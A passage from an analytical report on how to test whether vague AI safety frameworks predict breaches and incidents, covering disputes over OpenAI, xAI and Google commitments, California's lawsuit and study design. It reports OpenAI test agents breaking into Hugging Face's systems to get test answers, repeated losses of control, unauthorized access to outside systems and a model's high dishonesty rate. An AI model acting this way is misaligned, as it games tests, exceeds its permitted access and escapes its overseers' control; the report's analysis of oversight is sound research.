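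The example also shows a possible weakness in vagueness scores. In the illustrative scoring of OpenAI's two documents, the rule to halt development got only 2 points out of 6, which made it fairly precise. The rule is clear about what to do with a Critical model, but in August nobody knew whether Astra was one. A score that rates each rule separately won't capture uncertainty about which rule applies. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, remarks that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A rater who shared that view would presumably have given the framework a worse score.

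Readers can give probabilities for yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would release Astra by the end of September. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the August 7 statement, so the answer was yes. If readers without the framework had put the chance at 60%, they would have scored 0.16. If readers with the framework had taken the words "halt further development" as a sign of a long delay and said 40%, they would have scored 0.36. In that case, reading the framework would have made their forecasts worse, and a vagueness score alone could not have shown this.

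Astra's release made the news, so a fair test needs readers who did not follow it, and those may not be the people best able to understand the framework. It would be better to collect predictions the next time a company announces that it cannot rule out a capability, before it announces everything it will do in response. OpenAI's August 7 post gave the determination and the first response together, so predictions collected after it would have been too late for the question about pausing but early enough for the question about release.

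It is also difficult to write a neutral statement of the facts. The public knows only what OpenAI chose to publish about what it knew on the evening of August 6, and OpenAI made that choice after deciding how to respond. A company could describe the facts in a way that makes its response look obvious. Outside evaluators with access to the test results could write a more neutral statement, ideally before learning the company's decision.

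## Breaches, incidents and legal action as outcome data

Breaches and incidents give researchers two more possible outcome measures. A breach is conduct that violates a commitment in a company's safety framework. An incident is an event in which a model causes harm or escapes its developer's control, whether or not the company had promised to prevent it. Companies make their own threshold determinations, but outsiders can accuse a company of breaking a promise and may notice when a model gets into their computer systems. Researchers can record an incident by establishing what happened, but to record a breach they must also establish what the company promised, which is harder when the wording is vague.

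The Midas Project, the watchdog that Gallagher writes for, uses a public dashboard called Watchtower to track changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group has accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of failing to follow their own frameworks. As a campaigning group, it has an interest in finding violations, so researchers should compare each accusation with what the company wrote.

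### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's disputed clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this level also required safeguards against misalignment, in case a model deceives its developers or works against them, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

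OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors how the company's own staff use the model. OpenAI wrote that the system does not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", because it reviews activity only afterwards.

But OpenAI denied that its framework required more. It wrote in the system card that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability requires the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

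*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion as Calvin.

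All of these people took a position after the accusation, when they knew what was at stake, so an earlier reading is more useful. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, and it does not make autonomy a condition. This supports the Midas Project, but the list includes the word "probably", so even a careful reader with no stake in the dispute was not quite sure.

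Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, someone would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had required itself to rule out autonomy too, even its own reading of the clause might have triggered the safeguards. The Midas Project made a similar objection, pointing out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

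A researcher can therefore record with some confidence that OpenAI lacked the disputed safeguards, but not that it broke a promise. The date also matters, because Nolan describes the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February, and OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. The same dispute about a later model might concern only a voluntary policy.

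### Releases without risk tiers

The second accusation concerns that newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework. As Forlini describes it, OpenAI commits to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and to assign it a tier from one to three for each. The four are cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework's table of contents lists the same four under "Risk tiers."

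OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards don't mention tiers. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and again described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

This reply leaves open whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. The system cards show that OpenAI did not publish them, but it could have assigned them internally, which would be enough if it had promised only to assign them. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law separately requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how they implemented their frameworks. A missing tier could therefore violate the law even if OpenAI had kept the promise in its framework.

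The omission also matters more for some risks than for others, and most for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the voluntary policy, and the description of that level closely matches Tier 3, so readers could work out the likely tier for cyber offense. They could not do the same for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the voluntary policy includes no assessment of that risk. However, OpenAI might have a defense there, because it labels most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

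Researchers also have to decide what counts as one breach. Three releases with four missing tiers each could count as twelve breaches, three, or one continuing practice. The Midas Project counts by release. Researchers should choose the unit before looking at the data and use it for every company. Otherwise, OpenAI's breach count could grow twelvefold without any change in its conduct.

### xAI's numerical limit

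xAI left itself less room for argument. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) gave one of its conditions for deploying a model as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

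Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The company said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

Gallagher summarizes this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The model card is less direct and doesn't mention the threshold. The framework doesn't exempt coding models, and xAI wrote in the card that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on its own than when it only answers questions.

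The end of xAI's framework contains an exception that might cover this apparent breach. In a section on deployment decisions, xAI wrote that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It did not rely on this passage in the model card, but it could have. If raters scored each sentence separately for vagueness, they would give the 50% limit an excellent score and miss the exception several pages later. Raters should score a promise together with any exceptions to it, wherever they appear.

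The release also came before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have violated that law. xAI kept both the limit and the exception in the framework it published on December 30, 2025, which it says complies with SB 53. A similar release today could therefore also raise a legal question.

The two disputes show how much the wording affects what an outsider can establish:

| Question | xAI's limit | OpenAI's disputed clause |
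|---|---|---|
| When does the rule apply? | When xAI deploys a model | When a model has High cyber capability, or only when it also has long-range autonomy |
| Is there an accepted test? | Yes, a public benchmark with a stated limit | No robust test for long-range autonomy |
| What did the company report? | 71.9%, against a limit of 50% | No evidence of long-range autonomy |
| What defense remains? | The benefits of the release may outweigh the risk | The clause did not apply |

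Anyone can check the allegation against xAI by comparing 71.9 with 50. To establish a breach by OpenAI, a court or regulator would have to interpret the clause and then judge a capability that OpenAI itself could not measure well. The allegation against xAI is stronger mainly because xAI wrote a more precise promise. It would be perverse to count this against xAI's document in a validation study while giving OpenAI's the benefit of the doubt.

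A promise may be a poor safeguard even if outsiders can check whether it was kept. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" the risk of catastrophic misalignment. The limit is also generous, since a model could lie on 49% of MASK's questions and pass.

Gallagher reports almost exactly this result for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls the 49% figure an "honesty rate", but xAI's limit applies to dishonesty. She also describes the figure as just below the threshold, so she probably means dishonesty, in which case the model passed by one percentage point. If 49% is the honesty rate, dishonesty could be as high as 51%, and the model might have failed. A researcher should check xAI's own results before coding the case.

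Even if the model passed, a margin of one point is weak evidence that it was honest enough. If MASK's questions are treated as a random sample of possible questions, a 1,000-question test would have a margin of error of about three points. Reliably distinguishing 49% from 50% would take about 9,600 questions. A precise limit also gives a company a target, and xAI could have trained the model until it just passed. One result can't show that this happened, but if many models scored just below their companies' limits and few scored just above, researchers would have good reason to suspect it.

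### Google's updated Deep Think

The case against Google depends on facts that outsiders cannot see. Google had promised a new assessment after any "material increase in performance", and most people would consider Deep Think's jump on the reasoning test to be material. In its final answer, Google said it had run additional evaluations, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch".

Google's promise, as Gallagher quotes it, did not include publishing the new evaluations. If Google ran them before the release, it kept the promise, even though nobody outside the company could tell. If Gallagher is right that the updated Deep Think ran on an unannounced model, Google's first answer, that the old evaluations still applied, was misleading. That would be a different failing from skipping an evaluation. What Google did is in dispute, whereas in the other cases the companies' own publications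 establish most of the facts and the argument is about what they mean.

All of these accusations also depend on what companies chose to publish. Without xAI's model card, nobody outside the company would have known about the 71.9% figure, and OpenAI supplied much of the evidence about its own monitoring. The Midas Project would have had much less evidence against a company that published neither test results nor a framework.

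### The attack on Hugging Face

Incidents avoid some of these problems because outsiders can discover them without the company's help. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

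OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard of them.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research also wrote an independent report, but it is better evidence of an incident than of a breach of OpenAI's promises. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the groups examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded.

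Official statements also need checking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but in California's account, the agents were supposed to stay inside a research environment. A researcher who relied on the Pennsylvania statement might test OpenAI's conduct against its promises about releasing models instead of the relevant ones about internal testing.

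### Why the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rule

SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson added that the law is not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

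The law's definitions may explain this. Davis Wright Tremaine lists among the reportable events a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk that materializes. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI reprints in its framework, includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit both descriptions. But the definition also requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported harm close to that scale. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behavior by models, but only outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

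Saying that SB 53 "did not cover" the attack can be misleading, because the official was talking about the duty to report incidents. The law separately requires a developer to follow its own framework. That duty applies regardless of the number of injuries, so an event too small to report can still involve a breach of the framework.

Official incident reports would therefore be a very incomplete outcome measure. Pho writes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53's reporting rule did not cover those incidents either. A researcher who used only the state's reports might conclude that none of these companies had a serious incident in 2026. The state may hold other useful records. According to the law firm O'Melveny,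 large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and, according to his office's press release (2026), served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

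The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

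The allegation closest to a breach is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went ahead with testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The complaint's introduction doesn't name the policies. They could include the published frameworks, unpublished security rules or both. A ruling that OpenAI broke an unpublished rule would be evidence about its conduct but couldn't validate a score for a document that doesn't contain the rule.

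OpenAI has not accepted the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, which adds that OpenAI had notified the affected organizations. Pusateri does not answer the claim about internal policies in either version.

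The lawsuit does provide a rare estimate of how many incidents the public had missed. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. On those figures, the public knew of about a third at most. The true share could be lower, because OpenAI can't count incidents it never noticed, and Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of all those it knew about.

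This number makes it harder to compare companies. A subpoena helped reveal OpenAI's total, but most of its competitors have no equivalent figure. A dataset that counted 80 incidents for OpenAI and only disclosed incidents for other developers would mainly reflect who had been investigated. Until other companies provide figures on the same basis, it is fairer to count only OpenAI's publicly disclosed incidents.

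The possible penalties are a poor measure of how serious the conduct was. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which could cost far more.

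### Incidents without breaches and breaches without incidents

A company can keep every promise and still have an incident. For example, a developer that promised to isolate its test environment, and did so with great care, has not necessarily broken its promise if a model escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about. Incidents without a broken promise are more common when promises are vague, because vague promises are harder to break.

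A company can also break a commitment without causing a known incident. If xAI broke its promise about MASK, no known injury or break-in followed, and OpenAI's missing tiers would be another such breach. These failures still matter because people may rely on a promise or an assessment before anything goes wrong, but a study that used only incidents as its outcome would leave them out.

An alleged breach and an incident may be connected. In July, Fortune reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, the same type of safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The attack made that dispute much more important in practice, but it does not show that the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in February or that the missing safeguards would have stopped different models in July.

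A large advantage of using incidents as an outcome measure is that researchers can define them the same way for every company, regardless of what it promised. But researchers also need to know how much opportunity each company had for an incident. Suppose one developer has 80 incidents in 100,000 test runs and another has 10 in 5,000. The second developer's incident rate is two and a half times as high, although it has one-eighth as many incidents. Developers rarely publish the number of runs, and some tests are much riskier than others. Without information on both, incident counts will tend to make the companies that test the most, or have the most capable models, look careless.

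### A coding scheme for levels of proof

A dataset that labels each case simply "breach" or "no breach" would treat a watchdog's accusation and a court ruling as equally certain. A better dataset would record one of four levels of proof:

- **Alleged:** a watchdog, journalist or other outsider says it happened.
- **Admitted:** the company says it happened, or its own publications show it.
- **Charged:** a public authority has made the accusation in a formal legal case. The case can be civil, as California's is. An investigation or a subpoena is not enough.
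- **Found:** a court or regulator has ruled that it happened. This could be a regulator outside California, such as one in the European Union.

A company's admission is usually better evidence than a charge, because the company makes it without first having to defend itself to anyone, while a prosecutor may still lose. In its complaint, California states that it bases its allegations on "information and belief". Because the levels do not form a simple ranking, researchers should record every level a case has reached, with the date, and whether the company disputes it.

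They should code the conduct and the breach separately. xAI reported the 71.9% itself, but it has not said that the release broke its framework. The sources discussed above support the following codes:

| Case | The conduct or incident | The breach of a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | Admitted | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI: three releases without published risk tiers | Admitted, because the system cards contain none | Alleged; OpenAI says it complies with SB 53 |
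| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 released at 71.9% | Admitted | Alleged |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 Thinking released at a reported 49% | Alleged | None alleged; depends on what the 49% measures |
| Google: updated Deep Think released without a new evaluation | Alleged; Google says it ran more evaluations | Alleged |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Admitted | Charged, for unnamed internal policies |
| OpenAI: more than 80 losses of control in testing | Admitted to investigators, according to the complaint; charged | Charged as part of the same case |
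| OpenAI: hijacking of a German website | Alleged in press reports | No specific breach alleged |
| Anthropic and Meta: unauthorized access to outside systems | Admitted | No specific breach alleged |

Companies are fairly willing to publish awkward facts, and the second column contains many such admissions. They are much less willing to agree that those facts broke a promise, and the third column contains no admissions. A study that counted only admitted breaches would find none in this table, and one that required a formal charge would find breaches only at OpenAI. If the study also included allegations and counted each release separately, OpenAI would have four alleged breaches from its releases alone, compared with one each for xAI and Google.

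In this tiny sample of three companies, OpenAI received the best Safety Frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute and has the longest record of alleged breaches. That could mean good frameworks don't improve conduct, but it could equally reflect how much OpenAI publishes, how many models it releases and how closely watchdogs follow it.

The codes will change as cases proceed, which can take years. If California and OpenAI settle, the researcher should record the settlement separately instead of treating it as a finding. As in many SEC cases, the company might agree to pay without admitting anything, perhaps just to avoid handing over internal documents.

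## How to run a validation with about a dozen AI companies

SaferAI found twelve companies with a safety framework to rate, so a validation study will probably have about that many. Most of the study's design choices follow from this very small sample.

### What twelve companies can show

Suppose six of the twelve companies have vague frameworks and six have specific ones, and a researcher has found a fair way to record breaches. Over the next year, four of the vague companies commit a breach and none of the specific ones do. If vagueness had nothing to do with breaches, every group of four companies would be equally likely to be the four that committed one. There are 495 ways to choose four companies out of twelve. In 15 of them all four are vague, and in another 15 all four are specific. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided with a probability of 30/495, or about 0.06, which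 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. The version here is two-sided, so it counts lopsided splits in both directions. This is right for vagueness scores because specific companies could easily have the worse record. With five breaches, all by vague companies, 12 of the 792 possible choices are equally lopsided, so the probability falls to about 0.015.

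| Breaches among six vague companies | Breaches among six specific companies | Two-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.08 |

A single breach by one particular company can change 0.015 to 0.08. Companies dispute most of the alleged breaches in the current record, so one coding decision could determine whether the score appears to work.

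A study this small will also often miss real differences. If vague companies had a 60% chance of a breach and specific ones 20%, the study would find a significant difference at the 0.05 level only about 8% of the time. If the chances were 80% and 10%, it would find one only 44% of the time. The researcher would need roughly 27 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 20%. A result that isn't significant is therefore almost no evidence against the score.

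Ranking the companies from 1 to 12 helps a little, because splitting them into two groups discards information. If the four vaguest companies are the only ones that commit a breach, the two-sided p-value is 2/495, or 0.004. But the ranking has to be nearly perfect to reach the significance threshold. With four companies in breach, the AUC must be at least 0.875, and an AUC of 0.75 gives a p-value of about 0.21.

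### Scoring single commitments

The usual remedy for such a small sample is to score each commitment separately and test it against each model release. If each of 12 companies has 20 commitments and releases five models, the researcher has 1,200 observations instead of 12.

These observations are not independent. The same executives, lawyers and security staff stand behind all of a company's commitments, and a company that rushes a release may break several at once. The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs:

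design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of observations per company, 100 in this example, and *ρ* is the correlation between two outcomes at the same company. *ρ* is 0 if knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two always agree. The effective sample is the 1,200 observations divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent observations that would provide the same amount of information.

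| Correlation within a company (*ρ*) | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 24 |

Nobody knows the right value for AI companies of *ρ*, the correlation between observations from the same company, so a study should report its results for several values. Tracking more commitments would barely increase the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of companies divided by *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.3, ten times as many observations would raise it only from 39 to 40. Many of the 1,200 observations will also drop out because they involve conditional promises that did not apply to the release in question.

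This formula assumes that every observation from a company has the same score, as it would if the researcher scored whole documents. Scores for single commitments differ within a company, and then the loss is smaller:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* of the scores × *ρ* of the outcomes

If scores correlate at 0.2 within companies and outcomes at 0.3, the design effect is about 6.9 and the effective sample is about 173. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a commitment keeps the same score from one release to the next unless the company rewrites it. Still, the best reason to score single commitments is that the researcher can compare a vague promise with a precise one from the same company, which holds the company's size, culture and lawyers constant.

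The comparison can mislead because companies choose which promises to make precise. A promise to publish changes within 30 days is precise and easy to keep, while a promise to hold back a profitable model is harder to keep and often vaguer. If companies keep their precise promises more often, that may be because those promises are easier to keep. Raters should therefore score how hard each promise is to keep as well as how vague it is. The outcome measure also can't be whether the company broke the promise, since vague promises are harder to break. Using a common standard of conduct or the reader-prediction test would avoid that problem.

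Companies' texts also depend on each other. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers developers ready-made, public-domain wording based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It uses the same four risk categories as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If five companies adopt the same sentence from a template or a law, their five entries in the data amount to one test of that wording.

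Standard statistical corrections for clustered data tend to understate the uncertainty with only twelve clusters. A simpler approach is to shuffle the scores at random many times and count how often the shuffled scores match the outcomes as well as the real ones do. The researcher shuffles document scores among companies and commitment scores within each company. Each commitment keeps its new score across all releases.

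### Fixing the text and the rules

First, the researcher should save the exact text in force before each event. Zhu's nine silent replacements show that a version number isn't enough. Even METR's example framework has two versions, dated August 13 and November 18, 2025, and only the later one lists SB 53 among its sources. The researcher should store each file with a checksum, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if any character does.

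The event date should be when the company acted, not when the public found out. For the attack on Hugging Face, the documents to score are the ones in force when OpenAI ran the tests, even if OpenAI had revised them by the time California sued in November.

Raters then score the text without knowing the outcomes. A second team records the outcomes without seeing the scores, because someone who has just read a precise framework may judge the company more leniently. At least two people should rate every commitment independently, and the study should publish how often they agreed before any discussion. No existing score of safety frameworks includes this agreement rate for human raters.

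Before anyone scores anything, the researcher should publish the coding rules, including:

- which outcome is the main one, and in which direction the score should predict it;
- what counts as one breach, and which levels of proof are enough;
- how raters treat exceptions elsewhere in the document, tiers labeled exploratory, and companies with no framework.

Without such rules, a researcher can easily find a relationship by chance. Trying three versions of a score on four outcomes means running twelve tests. If no version predicts any outcome and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test reaches the 0.05 threshold is about 46%. The rules also have to include the predicted direction of the relationship, because a researcher could explain a result in either direction afterwards.

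### Releases at which nothing happened

Disputed releases are easy to find because someone has already written about them, but a dataset of only those would leave out most of what the companies did. A count of disputes, like a count of incidents, means little without the number of releases that could have led to one. The researcher therefore needs a list of every release by every company in the study, including those where nobody reported a problem.

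A company can also keep or break its promises during training and internal use, not only at release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before any final version of a model existed. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, would like to sell or at least supply the deeper access it recommends, but its point about timing is right. A study could cover these periods by adding an entry for each company and quarter. Most of these entries would have to be marked "unknown", which is more accurate than "no breach".

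### Placebo outcomes and control variables

A validation should include an outcome that the score should not predict. Hope and colleagues did this with price movements from before companies had to publish risk factors. For AI developers, copyright lawsuits might work. They depend on how large, rich and visible a company is, but a safety framework contains no promises about copyright. If a vagueness score predicted copyright lawsuits as well as it predicted unsafe conduct, the score would probably reflect the company's size or fame.

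The placebo test is imperfect because a company that is careless about copyright may also be careless about safety. With twelve companies, a placebo result near zero is also weak reassurance, because, like any other insignificant result, it may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a real relationship.

Three other variables could easily produce a false result: a company's size, the capability of its models and the outside scrutiny it receives. Reasonable, if crude, measures would be revenue for size, scores on a common set of benchmarks for capability, and the number of news reports for scrutiny.

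An ordinary regression can't handle all of these. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable, so four breaches are too few for even one. With so few companies, it works better to divide the twelve into six leading developers and six followers, and compare vague with specific companies only within each half. Suppose each half has three vague and three specific companies, and two of the vague ones in each half commit a breach. The two-sided probability of a result at least this extreme by chance is 0.08, compared with 0.06 without the division, so the division removes much of the influence of capability and weakens the evidence only slightly.

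The halves may not be balanced, because leading developers tend to have better frameworks. If five of the six leaders had specific frameworks, the comparison among leaders would depend on the one company with a vague framework, and no statistical method could make up for that.

The other way to control for a company's characteristics is to follow it over time. Zhu's data contain 306 commitments that developers materially changed, so a researcher could compare a company's conduct before and after it made a particular promise vaguer. But new models and new laws arrive over the same period, so the researcher would also need to compare promises that the company left unchanged.

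### Language models that know what happened

With hundreds of commitments to score, many researchers will use language models as raters, as Zhu did. But a model's training data may include reports of the outcomes. For a model trained after February 2026, these may include the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. If that model rates OpenAI's disputed clause as ambiguous, the rating could be based on the wording or on OpenAI's own statement that the clause was ambiguous. In the second case, the score would be partly a result of the dispute it is supposed to predict.

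Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) tested for it with events that nobody could have predicted from the text. For example, a model that reads a 2019 earnings call and lists Covid-19 among the coming risks is using knowledge of later events from its training data. They found signs of the bias when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and when they picked election winners from candidates' biographies. Telling a model to ignore later events did not reliably prevent the bias.

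In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models could recall the exact values of some economic figures from before their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data end. Instructing the models to use only earlier information did not prevent this. The models could not recall figures from after the cutoff, which suggests that testing them only on later events would solve the problem.

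Masking, which replaces names and dates with placeholders, is an alternative, but it probably wouldn't hide which company wrote a safety framework. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors found that models were very good at identifying the company in a masked text from small clues. Safety frameworks would be especially easy to recognize, because there are only about a dozen candidates and details such as "AI Safety Level 3", "critical capability levels" and a limit on the MASK benchmark each point to one developer.

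Masking can still be useful because it may keep a rater's opinion of a company from affecting the score. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin removed company names from news headlines and had a language model judge whether each headline was good news. Within the period covered by the model's training, trading on the masked headlines did better than trading on the originals. They concluded that the model's general impression of a company distracted it from the text, and that this affected the results more than its knowledge of later returns did. A rater with a firm opinion of xAI or Anthropic could be distracted in the same way.

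Deleting names and dates would also lower a document's specificity score. A placeholder such as "[ORGANIZATION]" or "[DATE]" at least preserves the count.

To measure how much hindsight remains, a researcher can ask the model which company wrote each masked passage and report how often it is right. A researcher can also compare an older model, trained before the dispute, with a newer one. Suppose the older model gives both disputed and undisputed clauses an average vagueness of 2.0, while the newer one gives the disputed clauses 3.0 and the undisputed ones 2.2. The newer model is slightly stricter in general, which accounts for 0.2 points of the 1.0-point increase for disputed clauses. The other 0.8 points look like hindsight, although the newer model might also be better at spotting real ambiguity.

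The safest design is to score today's frameworks, publish the scores, and wait to see what the companies do. Human and machine raters can't be influenced by outcomes that haven't happened yet. This approach is slow, since a dozen companies may produce only a few usable events a year.

### Official incident reports

Waiting helps only if someone records what happens at each company with similar care. Official reports could provide these records, since SB 53 requires the same kinds of incident report from all large developers. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Their Carnegie report describes an arrangement in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies check the claims.

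SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from January 2027 has to be anonymized and aggregated. Researchers therefore can't learn from these sources which company had an incident, which they need to know to compare it with that company's score. They could give the office their scores and ask it to do the comparison, but with so few companies, even a table without names might reveal which ones were in it.

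There may also be little to compare, since the reporting threshold excluded the attack on Hugging Face. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the early choices they list for the state is how to triage that information, meaning which reports officials pursue first. If officials start with reports from famous companies, the record used for validation will again be more complete for those companies than for others.

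*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that, in addition to changing the amount of reporting, would have California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law, although Newsom has signed two related bills, one on organizations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors. Common standards would let researchers measure every company's conduct against the same rule.

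The EU's Code of Practice produces a more regular record. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the code covers, even if nothing went wrong at the model's release. According to METR's example framework, developers generally reassess their most capable models on the market at least every six months, and report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some less severe harms.

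But these reports go to the AI Office, which has to protect confidential information, and the public gets summaries only where they are needed. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The EU's AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but their reports may not follow the same format.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which publishes its own risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

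This access has already produced a second opinion on a threshold, which a company's own publications cannot provide. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A researcher could record both views and use the gap between them as an outcome. If the gap tends to be wider where thresholds are vaguer, that would support the score.

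Other researchers will not be able to check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A validation can use those conclusions as data, but readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

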